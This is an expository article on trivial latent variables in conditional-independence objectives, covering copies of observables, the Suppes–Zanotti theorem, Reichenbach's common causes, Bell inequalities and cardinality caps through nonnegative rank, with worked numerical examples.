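# Trivial latents and the constraints that give conditional-independence objectives a meaningful answer

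## Hidden variables, dependence and how both are measured

A latent variable, or latent, is a variable that a model includes but nobody observes directly. Researchers often look for a latent that accounts for the dependence among the variables they do observe. If two measurements rise and fall together, for example, they look for a third quantity such that, once it is known, neither measurement gives further information about the other. This goal is a conditional-independence objective. On its own, the objective admits trivial latents, which satisfy the condition for every distribution and so explain nothing about any particular one. Researchers exclude them by adding constraints, such as a cap on the number of values the latent can take, a limit on its information or entropy, or a requirement that it be recoverable from each observed variable. Different constraints often select different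 latents for the same data.

### Two microphones and one voice

*From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026), a tutorial on recovering shared signals, describes two microphones that record the same speaker. Each recording contains the voice plus background noise that is independent of the voice and of the noise in the other recording. A listener can guess a good deal about one recording from the other, but only because both contain the voice. A listener who already has the voice itself learns nothing more about the second recording from the first.

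The two recordings are the observables, the variables whose joint distribution is the starting point. Call them X and Y, or X1 to Xn when there are more than two. The joint distribution P(x, y) assigns a probability to every pair of values, and summing it over y gives the distribution P(x) of X alone. X and Y are independent when P(x, y) = P(x) P(y) for every pair, so that learning the value of X leaves the probabilities for Y where they were. The voice is a latent, written Λ, and bringing it in means extending the joint distribution to P(x, y, λ). X and Y are conditionally independent given Λ when

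P(x, y | λ) = P(x | λ) P(y | λ)

for all x and y and for every λ of positive probability. A latent with this property is a mediator, and the property itself is mediation. With n observables the right-hand side has n factors, one for each.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses another standard example, many rolls of a die with unknown bias. No roll physically influences another, but the rolls are dependent for anyone who does not know the bias, because a run of sixes suggests that the die is loaded and so raises the probability of another six. Once that person knows the bias, the run no longer changes the probability of a six on the next roll. The example also shows that a latent need not be a function of the observables, because some uncertainty about the bias remains after any finite number of rolls.

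### Who looks for mediators

In latent class analysis, statisticians sort people or cases into unobserved classes within which the recorded answers are independent. In a textbook example with 1,000 people, 52% of those who read magazine A also read magazine B, compared with 28% of those who do not read A. The association disappears when the sample is split by education: 60% of the highly educated and 20% of the less educated read B, whether or not they read A. If nobody had recorded education, a latent variable with two classes could have taken its place.

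The same pattern appears in philosophy as Hans Reichenbach's common cause principle, published posthumously in 1956. Under this principle, if two events are positively correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause that makes them conditionally independent or, in his term, "screens off" one from the other. His example is a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady usually eat together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives the food a 0.1 probability of being tainted, and each actor a 0.8 probability of falling seriously ill if it is tainted and 0.1 if it is not. Each actor is then ill with probability 0.17, and both are ill with probability 0.073, well above the 0.029 that independence would imply. Given the state of the food, the two illnesses are independent. But when both actors are ill, the probability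 that the food was tainted is only about 0.88, so here too the observables leave the latent uncertain.

Under Reichenbach's principle, a common cause must come before its effects, make each of them more probable, and make them conditionally independent. The equation for mediation requires only the conditional independence, so finding a mediator does not establish that a common cause exists.

In *The common information of two dependent random variables* (1975), Wyner looked for the least information about X and Y that a mediator can carry, and connected the answer to the efficient coding of dependent sequences. Wentworth and Lorell instead want to know when two agents who make the same predictions about the observables, such as two people or a person and an AI system, must also share concepts. They treat each agent's concepts as latents and propose the natural latent, a mediator that also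 satisfies a second condition, redundancy.

### Entropy, information and the noisy copy

To compare latents that fall short of exact mediation one needs a measure of dependence, and the usual measures come from information theory. A pair of bits serves to illustrate them. In the noisy copy, X is a fair bit and Y equals X except that a flip occurs with probability 0.1. Karakasis and Saad take the same example from Wyner under the name "doubly symmetric binary source". Its joint distribution has four entries:

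| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| X = 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The entropy of a variable is its average uncertainty in bits:

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x).

Entropy is also the smallest average number of bits per draw needed to losslessly compress a long sequence of independent draws. X and Y are each equally often 0 and 1, so H(X) = H(Y) = 1 bit. Applying the same formula to the four entries of the table gives the joint entropy. The two entries of 0.45 together contribute 1.037 bits and the two entries of 0.05 contribute 0.432, so H(X,Y) = 1.469 bits.

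Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains about one variable for someone who knows another:

H(Y|X) = H(X,Y) − H(X).

For the noisy copy it is 0.469 bits, the entropy of the flip, because once X is known, the only remaining uncertainty is whether a flip occurred.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

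Here the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1.469 = 0.531 bits. Mutual information is symmetric in X and Y, is never negative, and is zero exactly when the two are independent. The theatre troupe's illnesses are markedly correlated, but their mutual information is only about 0.058 bits, partly because both illnesses are rare and so there is little uncertainty to remove.

Conditional mutual information is the dependence between X and Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows Λ:

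I(X;Y|Λ) = H(X|Λ) + H(Y|Λ) − H(X,Y|Λ).

The conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Λ) is the average, over the values of Λ, of the mutual information between X and Y given each value. The terms are never negative, so they cannot cancel, and the average is zero exactly when X and Y are independent at every value of Λ that has positive probability, which means that Λ is a mediator. Conditioning on a badly chosen latent can create dependence between observables that were independent. If X and Y are independent tosses of fair coins and Λ records whether they match, then I(X;Y) is zero, but someone who knows Λ can infer either toss from the other, so I(X;Y|Λ) is one bit.

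Three or more observables call for a measure that covers the whole set. Total correlation is the number of bits saved by describing all the variables together instead of one at a time:

TC(X1, …, Xn) = Σ H(Xi) − H(X1, …, Xn).

With two variables, total correlation is the same as mutual information. *Anchored Correlation Explanation* (2016), a paper on topic models for text, recommends thinking of it as total dependence, because it does not measure correlation in the modern sense. It can detect dependence that pairwise checks miss entirely. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, and let X3 be 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. Every pair is independent, but any two variables determine the third, and the total correlation is 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

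Write X, from here on, for the whole collection of observables when there are many. Conditional total correlation replaces each entropy by its conditional form,

TC(X|Λ) = Σ H(Xi|Λ) − H(X|Λ),

and it is zero exactly when Λ is a mediator. This quantity, or I(X;Y|Λ) when there are two observables, is the residual dependence.

### The objective

The distribution P(X) is fixed, since it describes the data. What remains free is how the latent relates to the data, that is, the probability of each value of Λ for each combination of observed values. Choosing P(Λ|X) settles the full joint distribution, because P(X, Λ) = P(X) P(Λ|X), and every latent anyone could define alongside the observables corresponds to some such choice. The objective is then

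choose P(Λ|X) to minimize TC(X|Λ).

Conditioning one variable on another does not imply that the second causes the first. The voice produces the two recordings, but we can still describe it by the probability of each possible voice given those recordings.

Wentworth and Lorell define the failure of mediation differently, through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, this is the average of log₂(P/Q) with outcomes drawn from P. It amounts to the number of extra bits per outcome that one pays for using a code designed for Q on data that follow P, and it is zero only when P and Q agree. Their mediation error is the divergence between the actual joint distribution and the one that would hold if the observables depended on one another only through Λ:

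D( P(X, Λ) ‖ P(Λ) Π P(Xi|Λ) ).

This is residual dependence again. Written out, the divergence is the average of

log₂ [ P(x, λ) / ( P(λ) Π P(xi|λ) ) ].

Since P(x, λ) = P(λ) P(x|λ), the factor P(λ) cancels, which leaves the average of log₂ P(x|λ) − Σ log₂ P(xi|λ). By the definition of conditional entropy, the average of log₂ P(x|λ) is −H(X|Λ), and the average of each log₂ P(xi|λ) is −H(Xi|Λ). The sum is therefore

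Σ H(Xi|Λ) − H(X|Λ) = TC(X|Λ).

So a result about mediation error applies to residual dependence without translation, provided both use the same unit.

Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation*, turned the objective into a working method, CorEx. It maximizes the reduction TC(X) − TC(X|Λ), which is equivalent to minimizing TC(X|Λ) because TC(X) is fixed. On a personality survey of fifty statements with about ten thousand respondents, CorEx sorted the statements into five groups that exactly matched the five traits the test was designed to measure. The other standard clustering methods in their comparison did not recover the groups exactly, even when given the correct number of clusters.

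The result is good evidence that latents chosen this way can be meaningful, but it is not evidence for the objective without constraints. CorEx limits each latent to k values, with k set in advance, and for the survey it used several latents, each assigned its own group of statements. Ver Steeg and Galstyan describe their aim as finding the simplest explanation that accounts for the most correlation, but in their basic formula only the limit of k values concerns simplicity.

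Their reduction also has a form that shows what the objective rewards. Substituting H(Xi|Λ) = H(Xi) − I(Xi;Λ), and likewise for the whole collection, gives

TC(X|Λ) = TC(X) − Σ I(Xi;Λ) + I(X;Λ).

Residual dependence falls as the latent carries more information about each observable separately, and rises as it carries more information about all of them together. Information that several observables share counts several times in the sum and only once in the final term, so including it in the latent lowers the residual dependence. A detail that concerns a single observable and is independent of the rest adds the same amount to both terms, so including it changes nothing. *Daniel C's Shortform*, a series of notes on the forum LessWrong, uses the same expansion and points out that an empty latent, which carries no information, has a mediation error equal to the total correlation. For the noisy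 copy, that error is 0.531 bits.

Now let Λ be a second noisy reading of X, with errors independent of the flip that produces Y. The residual dependence falls from 0.531 bits to 0.412 at an error rate of 0.25, to 0.211 at 0.1, and to 0.025 at 0.01. At an error rate of zero, Λ equals X and the residual dependence is zero. This is a perfect latent by the objective alone, although it only repeats one of the two bits it was meant to explain. Ruling out latents that copy the data requires a further constraint.

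## Why a copy of the observables always succeeds

In the noisy copy, a latent equal to X leaves no residual dependence. A similar latent exists for every joint distribution and any number of observables. Let Λ = (X1, …, Xn), the full list of observed values. Anyone who knows the list knows each entry, so

H(Xi|Λ) = 0 for every i, and H(X|Λ) = 0;

TC(X|Λ) = Σ H(Xi|Λ) − H(X|Λ) = 0.

The proof uses no property of P(X). It can also be stated in probabilities. Each observable has only one possible value once Λ is known, so both sides of the mediation equation equal one. This version also covers continuous variables.

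Copying all but one of the observables is enough for mediation. If Λ = (X1, …, Xn−1), only Xn is still uncertain, so H(X|Λ) = H(Xn|Λ), every other term in the sum is zero, and the residual dependence is H(Xn|Λ) − H(Xn|Λ) = 0. Dependence needs at least two uncertain variables. With two observables X and Y, either Λ = X or Λ = Y is therefore enough. Wentworth and Lorell use these two latents to prove that their redundancy condition is necessary.

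If a latent copies all but two observables, those two can still be dependent given the latent. In the earlier example of three bits, where X3 records whether X1 and X2 differ, X2 and X3 determine each other once X1 is known, so a latent that stores only X1 leaves one bit of dependence. The same happens with any number of bits when the last one is the parity of the others. Copying all but one observable is therefore the minimum that works for every distribution, although particular distributions may need fewer copies.

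In the noisy-copy example, the objective gives a perfect score to X, Y and the pair (X, Y). These latents differ because X and Y sometimes disagree and the pair has higher entropy than either, but residual dependence is zero for all three, so it can't be used to choose among them.

Reichenbach also requires a common cause to make its effects more probable, but these copies meet that requirement too. Hofer-Szabó, Rédei and Szabó (2008), in *On Reichenbach's common cause principle and Reichenbach's notion of common cause*, point out that either of two correlated events satisfies all his probabilistic conditions as a common cause of the pair. In the theatre troupe, the leading man's illness, treated as the cause, makes his own illness certain and raises the probability of the leading lady's illness from 0.12 to 0.43. Given his state of health, the two illnesses are trivially independent. Only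 the requirement that a cause come before its effects rules this out. Hofer-Szabó et al. therefore call a common cause "proper" only if it differs from each of the two events with positive probability.

### Row numbers in a finite sample

Researchers usually compute dependence from the frequencies in N rows of data, not from the distribution P(X). If Λ is the row number, conditioning on it leaves a single value of each observable, so the measured residual dependence is zero. This holds for any data set, including a table of random digits. In the survey of 1,000 magazine readers, the row number removes the association between the two magazines as well as education does, but it has 1,000 values and an entropy of about 10 bits, while education has only two values.

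A row number has no value for a person outside the survey, so testing on held-out data, the usual protection against overfitting, rules it out. The copy passes the same test because it has a value for every new person and leaves zero residual dependence on the true distribution as well as on the sample.

Small classes can also have the opposite effect and make independent variables look dependent. Suppose X and Y are independent fair bits and a latent groups the rows into random pairs. Within a pair, the measured dependence is one bit if both X and Y differ between the two rows, which happens with probability 1/4, and zero otherwise. The average is therefore 0.25 bits, although the true dependence is zero. Splitting every pair into single rows reduces the measured dependence to zero, but this drop is not evidence that the finer classes are meaningful.

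### Adding detail to a latent

Suppose a latent Λ is already in place and someone adds a further variable F to it. The expansion of residual dependence given earlier, applied within each value of Λ, becomes

TC(X|Λ,F) = TC(X|Λ) − Σ I(Xi;F|Λ) + I(X;F|Λ).

Let F be a function of a single observable Xk. Then I(Xk;F|Λ) and I(X;F|Λ) both equal H(F|Λ), because Xk alone settles F. These two terms cancel, which leaves

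TC(X|Λ,F) = TC(X|Λ) − Σ I(Xi;F|Λ), with the sum over every i except k.

None of the terms in the sum is negative, so the addition never increases residual dependence. If Λ is a mediator, so is Λ together with F. Repeating this step for each observable produces a latent that contains the whole copy. A search that adds details of one observable at a time therefore incurs no penalty at any step toward the copy.

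Adding a detail that depends on several observables at once can increase the residual dependence, as with the two coin tosses that become dependent once we know whether they match. If the tosses are bits X1 and X2, we can add F = X1 XOR X2, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they agree, to a constant latent. F is independent of each bit separately, so I(X1;F) and I(X2;F) are both zero and don't offset the last term of the expansion, I(X;F), which is one bit. Adding X1 as well makes the latent determine both bits, so the residual dependence returns to zero.

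In the noisy copy, X XOR Y is 1 when the flip occurred and 0 otherwise. A latent that stores only this value raises the residual dependence from 0.531 bits to 1 bit, because X determines Y once we know whether the flip occurred.

In a causal model, a collider is a variable with two causes, such as the XOR of two independent bits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a collider is the only causal structure on three variables that implies exactly the pattern where two variables are independent until one conditions on the third. Algorithms that infer causal structure from data therefore search for this pattern.

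### The Suppes–Zanotti theorem

In the philosophy of causation, the copy is the key step in a proof by Suppes and Zanotti (1981). *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?* defines a common cause of a set of two-valued variables as a variable λ that makes them conditionally independent, and proves that such a λ exists if and only if the variables have a joint probability distribution.

If λ exists, so does a joint distribution. At each value of λ, the probability of any pattern of outcomes is the product of the individual probabilities, and averaging these products over λ gives a probability for every pattern.

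For the other direction, suppose the joint distribution exists and each variable takes the value 1 or −1. Together, the n variables divide the possible outcomes into 2ⁿ cells, one for each pattern of values. Suppes and Zanotti assign a different number to each cell and let λ be the number of the cell containing the outcome. Every variable is constant within a cell, so the expected value of any product of the variables there equals the product of their expected values, and the variables are independent given λ.

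This λ is the copy, since its value encodes the complete pattern. For ten yes-or-no questions, it has 1,024 values. It is also deterministic, meaning that no variable has any variance left once λ is known. Suppes (1988), in *Probabilistic Causality in Space and Time*, restates the result as a corollary that every joint distribution is a mixture of distributions in which the variables are independent. When the latent is the copy, each component puts all its probability on a single pattern.

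Suppes and Zanotti wrote that the "artificial character" of λ severely limits its scientific interest, and they ended the 1981 paper with a different kind of latent. Let X and Y be jointly normal with positive correlation ρ, and add a third normal variable Z whose correlation with each of them is √ρ. The partial correlation of X and Y with Z held constant is proportional to ρ − √ρ·√ρ, which is zero. Because the variables are normal, X and Y are therefore conditionally independent given Z. When ρ is 0.64, for example, Z has a correlation of 0.8 with each observable and leaves 36% of the variance of each unexplained.

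Z mediates perfectly between X and Y, but so does a copy of either one. Any normal latent whose correlations with X and Y are a and b is a perfect mediator as long as a × b = ρ. With ρ = 0.64, choosing a = 1 and b = 0.64 makes the latent a copy of X, and choosing a = 0.64 and b = 1 makes it a copy of Y. Z lies between these two copies on a continuous range of perfect mediators.

### Manufacturing a common cause

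Reichenbach's definition of a common cause is stricter than Suppes and Zanotti's criterion. It requires a single event, which either happens or does not, that makes each of the correlated events more probable. Hofer-Szabó and colleagues proved that any classical probability space (a set of outcomes with a collection of events and their probabilities) can still be extended to contain a proper common cause of this kind for each pair in any finite set of positively correlated pairs.

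The construction splits every outcome into two versions, labeled 1 and 2, and divides the outcome's probability between them, so every original event keeps its probability. C is the event that the label is 1. The remaining step is to choose the division so that the two correlated events are independent given either label.

The noisy copy satisfies all of Reichenbach's probabilistic conditions with only two labels, and it copies neither bit exactly. Label 1 goes to every case in which at least one bit is 1, and to a randomly chosen one in 81 of the cases in which both are 0. Label 2 goes to the rest. Label 1 therefore has probability 0.55 + 0.45/81 = 5/9. Among the cases with label 1, X and Y each equal 1 with probability 0.5/(5/9) = 0.9, and both equal 1 with probability 0.45/(5/9) = 0.81. Since 0.81 = 0.9 × 0.9, the bits are independent given label 1. They are trivially independent given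 label 2, because both are always 0. The labels come only from applying a partly random rule to data already observed.

Repeating the construction on the extended space gives a second correlated pair a common cause and leaves the first common cause intact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a stronger, later result that every classical probability space fits inside a larger one in which every correlated pair has a common cause, including pairs that appear only in the extension. The unit interval with uniform probability is already such a space, because its events can be divided as finely as one likes.

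Because of these results, nobody can disprove Reichenbach's principle by producing a correlation for which the known events include no common cause. A defender can always reply that the cause is hidden. But according to the same encyclopedia entry, the existence of an extension does not show that the principle is true. It counts as support only if the extended space belongs to a scientific theory with evidence behind it.

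Hofer-Szabó and his co-authors also conclude that no supplementary condition on the probabilities of C and of the two events given C or its absence can make the principle refutable, because their construction works for every set of such values compatible with Reichenbach's conditions and the observed correlation. This is slightly too strong, because one could require that both events always occur when C does and never occur without it. That condition concerns only those probabilities, yet no event can satisfy it for the noisy copy, where the bits sometimes disagree. Numerical restrictions that conflict with the observed correlation can therefore exclude common causes.

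### Is the criterion empty?

Any variables with a joint distribution have some mediator that makes them conditionally independent, so the existence of one conveys no information about them. Conditional independence can still be valuable as a criterion of explanation when the claim is about a particular latent. For example, the survey could have refuted the claim that education makes readership of the two magazines independent, because the researchers recorded education separately and readership of the two might still have been associated among the highly educated.

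A mediator may not even exist when the observables have no joint distribution. *Causality and Symmetry* (Suppes and Zanotti, 1984) gives an example with three variables that each take the values 1 and −1 equally often, where every pair has a correlation of −1/2. Any two of them have a joint distribution, in which they agree with probability 1/4. If all three had a joint distribution, the expected number of agreeing pairs would be 3/4. But among three variables with only two possible values, at least one pair always agrees, so the expected number must be at least 1. No joint distribution of all three exists, and by the theorem neither does a mediator.

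Such a case can arise only if nobody observes all three variables together, and experiments on entangled particles have this form. Two particles fly apart to two detectors. The experimenter measures spin along direction A or A′ at one detector and along B or B′ at the other, recording 1 or −1 each time. Each run yields one result from each side, so the data contain four pairs of variables and never all four variables at once. Suppose nevertheless that the four have a joint distribution. In every case the quantity

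AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′)

equals 2 or −2, because one of the brackets is zero and the other is 2 or −2. Its average must therefore lie between −2 and 2. This is one of Bell's inequalities, named after the physicist John Bell.

Quantum mechanics gives the average product of two results as −cos θ, where θ is the angle between the directions. With A at 0°, A′ at 90°, B at 45° and B′ at −45°, the total is about −2.83. Experiments have confirmed the quantum correlations. Arthur Fine proved in 1982 that the four variables have a joint distribution if and only if the full set of Bell's inequalities holds. This total violates one of them, so the four variables have no joint distribution, and no mediator for all four exists, not even a copy.

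The result applies to a single latent shared by all four pairs. Hofer-Szabó and colleagues stress that the usual derivation of Bell's inequality assumes this shared latent, while Reichenbach's principle requires only that each correlation have a common cause, which may differ from pair to pair. Ruling out separate causes requires stronger assumptions, including that the hidden causes are independent of the experimenters' choice of directions. The mediator in a conditional-independence objective is a single latent for all the observables, so the Suppes–Zanotti theorem is the relevant one.

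Bell experiments show that the criterion can rule something out in principle, but they offer little help with an ordinary table of data. When every row records every observable, the table supplies a joint distribution, so a copy of the observables satisfies the criterion. Suppes drew this conclusion for latent trait models, in which psychologists explain test answers by an underlying ability. He wrote that such a trait can always be found if it is unrestricted, and that the literature on these models had not generally recognized this. Exceptions are unusual. For example, nobody can observe the same person's score both with and without a practice test beforehand, so those two scores have no observed joint distribution.

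Suppes and Zanotti regarded conditional independence as an important milestone in an investigation, but they wrote that satisfying it does not end the search for causes. An example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen supports their view. A particle strikes an atom, which emits two particles in one of two matched pairs of directions, each pair with probability 1/2. Conservation of momentum guarantees the match. San Pedro and Suárez (2008), in *The Principle of Common Cause and Indeterminism*, explain that if the process is genuinely random, even a full description of the collision leaves the two directions perfectly correlated. The collision, which is the actual common cause, therefore fails to mediate between the directions, while a record of one particle's direction mediates perfectly even though it is an effect of the collision. San Pedro and Suárez still hold that conditional independence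 has some explanatory force apart from any causal claim. If it does, the copy has that force too, and the criterion still gives no reason to prefer a more informative latent.

The alternative is to restrict the latent. Suppes describes a result by Paul Holland and Paul Rosenbaum for tests of ability, which assumes that the trait is a single number and that a higher value never makes a correct answer less likely. Together with conditional independence, these assumptions imply forms of positive association among the answers, which data can contradict. They also exclude the full copy of the noisy bits, because the patterns (0, 1) and (1, 0) both occur, and whichever has the higher latent value, one of the bits falls as the latent rises from one pattern to the other. But a copy of X alone satisfies the assumptions, since raising it from 0 to 1 raises the probability that Y equals 1 from 0.1 to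 0.9.

A symmetry requirement also excludes that copy. In the 1984 paper, Suppes and Zanotti called the λ from their proof "physically very unsatisfactory" and considered pairs of variables for which the two kinds of mismatch are equally likely, as they are in the noisy copy. They required the latent to give both variables the same expected value at each of its own values. The average product of the variables is then an average of squares, so such a latent can exist only if the correlation is not negative. They also proved that the latent cannot be deterministic if the correlation is strictly between 0 and 1. For the noisy copy, this rules out X, Y and the pair. It still allows the random label under which each bit has a 0.9 probability of being 1 given label 1 and a 0.9 probability of being 0 given label 2, but that label is not unique, since the same construction works with any shared probability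 from 0.9 to 1.

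## Limiting how many values the latent can take

The most direct restriction is a cap on the latent's cardinality, the number of distinct values it can take. Statisticians have used such caps since the 1950s, when Paul Lazarsfeld introduced the latent class model as a way to find groups in a population. In a model with k classes, the class is a mediator with k values:

P(x1, …, xn) = Σ P(Λ = j) P(x1 | Λ = j) ⋯ P(xn | Λ = j), with the sum over j = 1, …, k.

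In the magazine survey, k was 2 and the classes were the two levels of education. How much a cap excludes depends on the number of observables and how many values each has.

### Classes as layers of a table

The joint distribution of two observables is a table M with a row for each value of X and a column for each value of Y. Within class j the observables are independent, so the class adds P(j) P(x|j) P(y|j) to the cell at x and y. Put the numbers P(j) P(x|j) in a column uj and the numbers P(y|j) in a row vj. Class j then contributes a layer uj vj, in which every row is a multiple of vj. Such a layer is a matrix of rank one, and the table is the sum of the layers:

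M = u1 v1 + u2 v2 + … + uk vk.

None of the numbers is negative, so this is a nonnegative factorization. For example, if Λ = X in the noisy copy, each of the two layers keeps one row of the table and has zeros in the other.

*Information-theoretic approximations of the nonnegative rank* (Braun, Jain and colleagues, 2013) explains that, conversely, any nonnegative factorization of a probability table gives a mediator. The latent is the layer an outcome comes from. Each layer's probability is the sum of its entries, and X and Y are independent within a layer because it has rank one. Finding a mediator with k values is therefore the same problem as splitting the table into k nonnegative layers of rank one.

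The nonnegative rank of a table is the smallest number of nonnegative layers that add up to the table, which is also the smallest number of values a mediator can take. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) points out that the ordinary rank, which allows negative numbers in the layers, is never larger. With n observables, the table has n dimensions and each layer is a product of n lists, but the definition is otherwise the same.

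### When the cap excludes nothing

With two observables X and Y, a copy of the one with fewer values is a mediator, so the nonnegative rank is at most min(|X|, |Y|), where |X| is the number of values X can take. With more observables, the latent can copy all of them except the one with the most values. Multiplying the numbers of values of the copied observables gives an upper bound on how many values the latent needs. For ten yes-or-no questions, the bound is 2^9 = 512.

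No smaller number works for every distribution. Montúfar (2010), in *Mixture decompositions of exponential families using a decomposition of their sample spaces*, proves this for N observables with q values each, where q is a power of a prime and the bound is q^(N−1). A short argument covers all alphabet sizes. Suppose the values of each observable are numbered from 0, and the observable with the most values equals the sum of the others modulo its own number of values. Changing any single observable then breaks this equality. If an observable could take two values within a class, independence would give positive probability to two patterns that differ only in that observable, and at least one of them would break the equality. Each class therefore contains a single pattern, so there must be at least as many classes as combinations of the other observables' values.

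Capping the latent at k values excludes no joint distribution of X and Y when k is at least min(|X|, |Y|), because the latent can then copy the observable with fewer values. *Entropic Latent Variable Discovery* (Kocaoglu, Shakkottai and colleagues, 2018) therefore treats the search for a mediator between two observables as nontrivial only when k is below that bound.

When the cap is below the bound, a distribution may have no mediator that satisfies it. Kocaoglu and his co-authors drew random distributions in which a latent with k values influences X and Y, and X also influences Y directly. They proved that, with probability 1, no latent with k values mediates between X and Y in such a distribution. A mediator with k values would build the table from k layers, giving it an ordinary rank of at most k, while a random table has the highest rank its size permits.

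### Finding the nonnegative rank

Ordinary rank is easy to compute, and for small tables it equals the nonnegative rank. *Tensors of Nonnegative Rank Two* (Allman, Rhodes and colleagues, 2013) notes that a nonnegative table of rank 2 always has nonnegative rank 2. Since the nonnegative rank cannot exceed min(|X|, |Y|), the two ranks can differ only if both observables have at least four values.

*The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of hard computational problems, gives an example from 1974 of exactly that size. In terms of probability, let X be one of four points on a circle, all equally likely, and let Y be either the same point or the next one clockwise, with probability 1/2 each:

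| | Y = 1 | Y = 2 | Y = 3 | Y = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 2 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| X = 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| X = 4 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |

The first and third rows have the same sum as the second and fourth, so the ordinary rank is only 3. Yet a mediator needs four values, because each of the four cells where Y = X needs its own class. If a single class included both X = Y = 1 and X = Y = 2, independence within the class would force it to include X = 2, Y = 1 as well, which never occurs. Every other pair of these cells leads to a similar impossible combination.

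Computing the nonnegative rank is NP-hard, so no algorithm can find it for every table in time polynomial in the table's size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Stephen Vavasis published a proof of NP-hardness in 2009, and Shitov (2016), in *The nonnegative rank of a matrix*, gave a short one and traced the result to an older lemma stated in different terms. For a fixed k, a polynomial-time method can check whether the nonnegative rank is at most k by deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution, but the exponent grows with k². *Introduction to Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) calls this method impractical even for checking whether a 4×4 table has nonnegative rank 3. It also describes a heuristic program that can factor tables with a few dozen rows and columns but is not guaranteed to succeed.

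The ban on negative numbers complicates the problem in two further ways. The smallest factorization of a table of rational probabilities can require irrational numbers, so a search restricted to fractions can overestimate the nonnegative rank. *A universality theorem for nonnegative matrix factorizations* (2016) shows that computing the nonnegative rank is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

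These results concern the worst case. For a particular table, any explicit factorization gives an upper bound, and the ordinary rank gives a lower bound. The pattern of zeros can raise the lower bound, as it does for the four points on a circle. According to Braun and colleagues, most known lower bounds rely on zeros alone, so they are useless for a table with no zeros.

### Two bits and two classes

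In the noisy copy, each observable has two values, so k = 2 is already at the bound. With this cap, the latent can't be the pair (X, Y), which has four values, but it can still be a copy of X or of Y.

It allows many other latents too. A two-class model has five parameters: the size of one class and the probability that each bit equals 1 in each class. The four entries of the table sum to 1, so they supply only three independent numbers. Here are two of the solutions:

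| | Size | P(X = 1) | P(Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of X, class 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Copy of X, class 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Symmetric latent, class 1 | 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| Symmetric latent, class 2 | 0.5 | 0.947 | 0.947 |

Both reproduce the table exactly. For the symmetric latent, which Wyner's measure also selects, the probability that both bits equal 1 is 0.5 × 0.053² + 0.5 × 0.947² = 0.45.

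The two solutions can give the same person different class probabilities. If a person has X = 1 and Y = 0, the first solution places them in class 2 with certainty, while the second gives even odds. A copy of Y fits equally well but would place the same person in class 1.

These latents belong to a continuous family. Let the classes be equally large, and let e and f be the probabilities that X and Y differ from the class label. The two bits then disagree with probability 0.1 whenever

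(1 − 2e)(1 − 2f) = 0.8.

As e rises from 0 to 0.1, the latent changes from a copy of X, through the symmetric latent, to a copy of Y. The class sizes can also vary, from 4/9 to 5/9. The label of probability 5/9 that gave the noisy copy a Reichenbachian common cause is at one end of that range.

Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008) report in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* that Joseph Kruskal pointed out that two-way tables lack a unique decomposition whenever there are two or more classes. The layers add up to a product of two matrices, and inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between them leaves the product unchanged. If all the entries of the two matrices are positive, a small enough such change keeps them positive and produces a different latent. Zeros can prevent this. For instance, when Y always equals X, the only two-valued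 mediator is X itself, apart from a swap of its labels.

### A third bit

We add a third bit Z, give every pair of bits the same table as the noisy copy, and require the joint distribution to stay the same when all three bits are flipped. These conditions fix all eight probabilities. The patterns 000 and 111 have probability 0.425 each, and the other six have 0.025 each.

For each bit, let s be the difference between its probability of being 1 in class 2 and in class 1. If the classes are equally large, the covariance of two bits is a quarter of the product of their s values. Unequal classes would break the symmetry between 0 and 1, so they cannot occur here. Each pair has a covariance of 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.2, which gives three equations:

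sX sY = 0.8, sX sZ = 0.8, sY sZ = 0.8.

The equations force all three differences to equal √0.8, or about 0.894, apart from a change of sign that swaps the labels. Each bit therefore differs from the class label with probability 0.053. Two bits gave only one equation for two unknowns, but with three bits the symmetric latent is the only two-class solution.

The copy of X no longer makes the other two bits independent. When X = 0, each of them is 0 with probability 0.9, so under independence both would be 0 with probability 0.81, but the actual probability is 0.85. A copy of both X and Y would still mediate, but it needs four values. In this case, limiting the latent to two values excludes every copy and selects one latent.

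The same holds for nearly every distribution that two classes can generate on three bits. The model has seven parameters, one for the class sizes and two for each bit, and the table has 2³ − 1 = 7 degrees of freedom. Statisticians call the model generically identifiable, which means that the distribution determines the parameters up to relabeling, except on a set of parameter values of measure zero. One exception is when Z has the same distribution in both classes. Z then carries no information about the class, and the other two bits again allow a continuous family of solutions.

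Some joint distributions of three bits have no two-valued mediator, even though the model has as many free parameters as the table. With two classes, the covariance of any two bits is proportional to the product of their differences in probability between the classes. Each bit's difference therefore appears twice when the three covariances are multiplied, so their product cannot be negative. This rules out a two-valued mediator for a race with one winner among three equally matched entrants, where each bit records whether a given entrant won. Two entrants never both win, so all three covariances are negative, and so is their product.

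The 2013 paper by Allman, Rhodes and colleagues gives the complete set of inequalities that three bits must satisfy to have a two-valued mediator. These amount to three requirements. The product of the three covariances must not be negative. Splitting the data by one bit must not reverse the association between the other two. If two bits have no association overall, splitting the data by the third must not create one. This last requirement excludes the three-bit parity table, whose mediators need four values.

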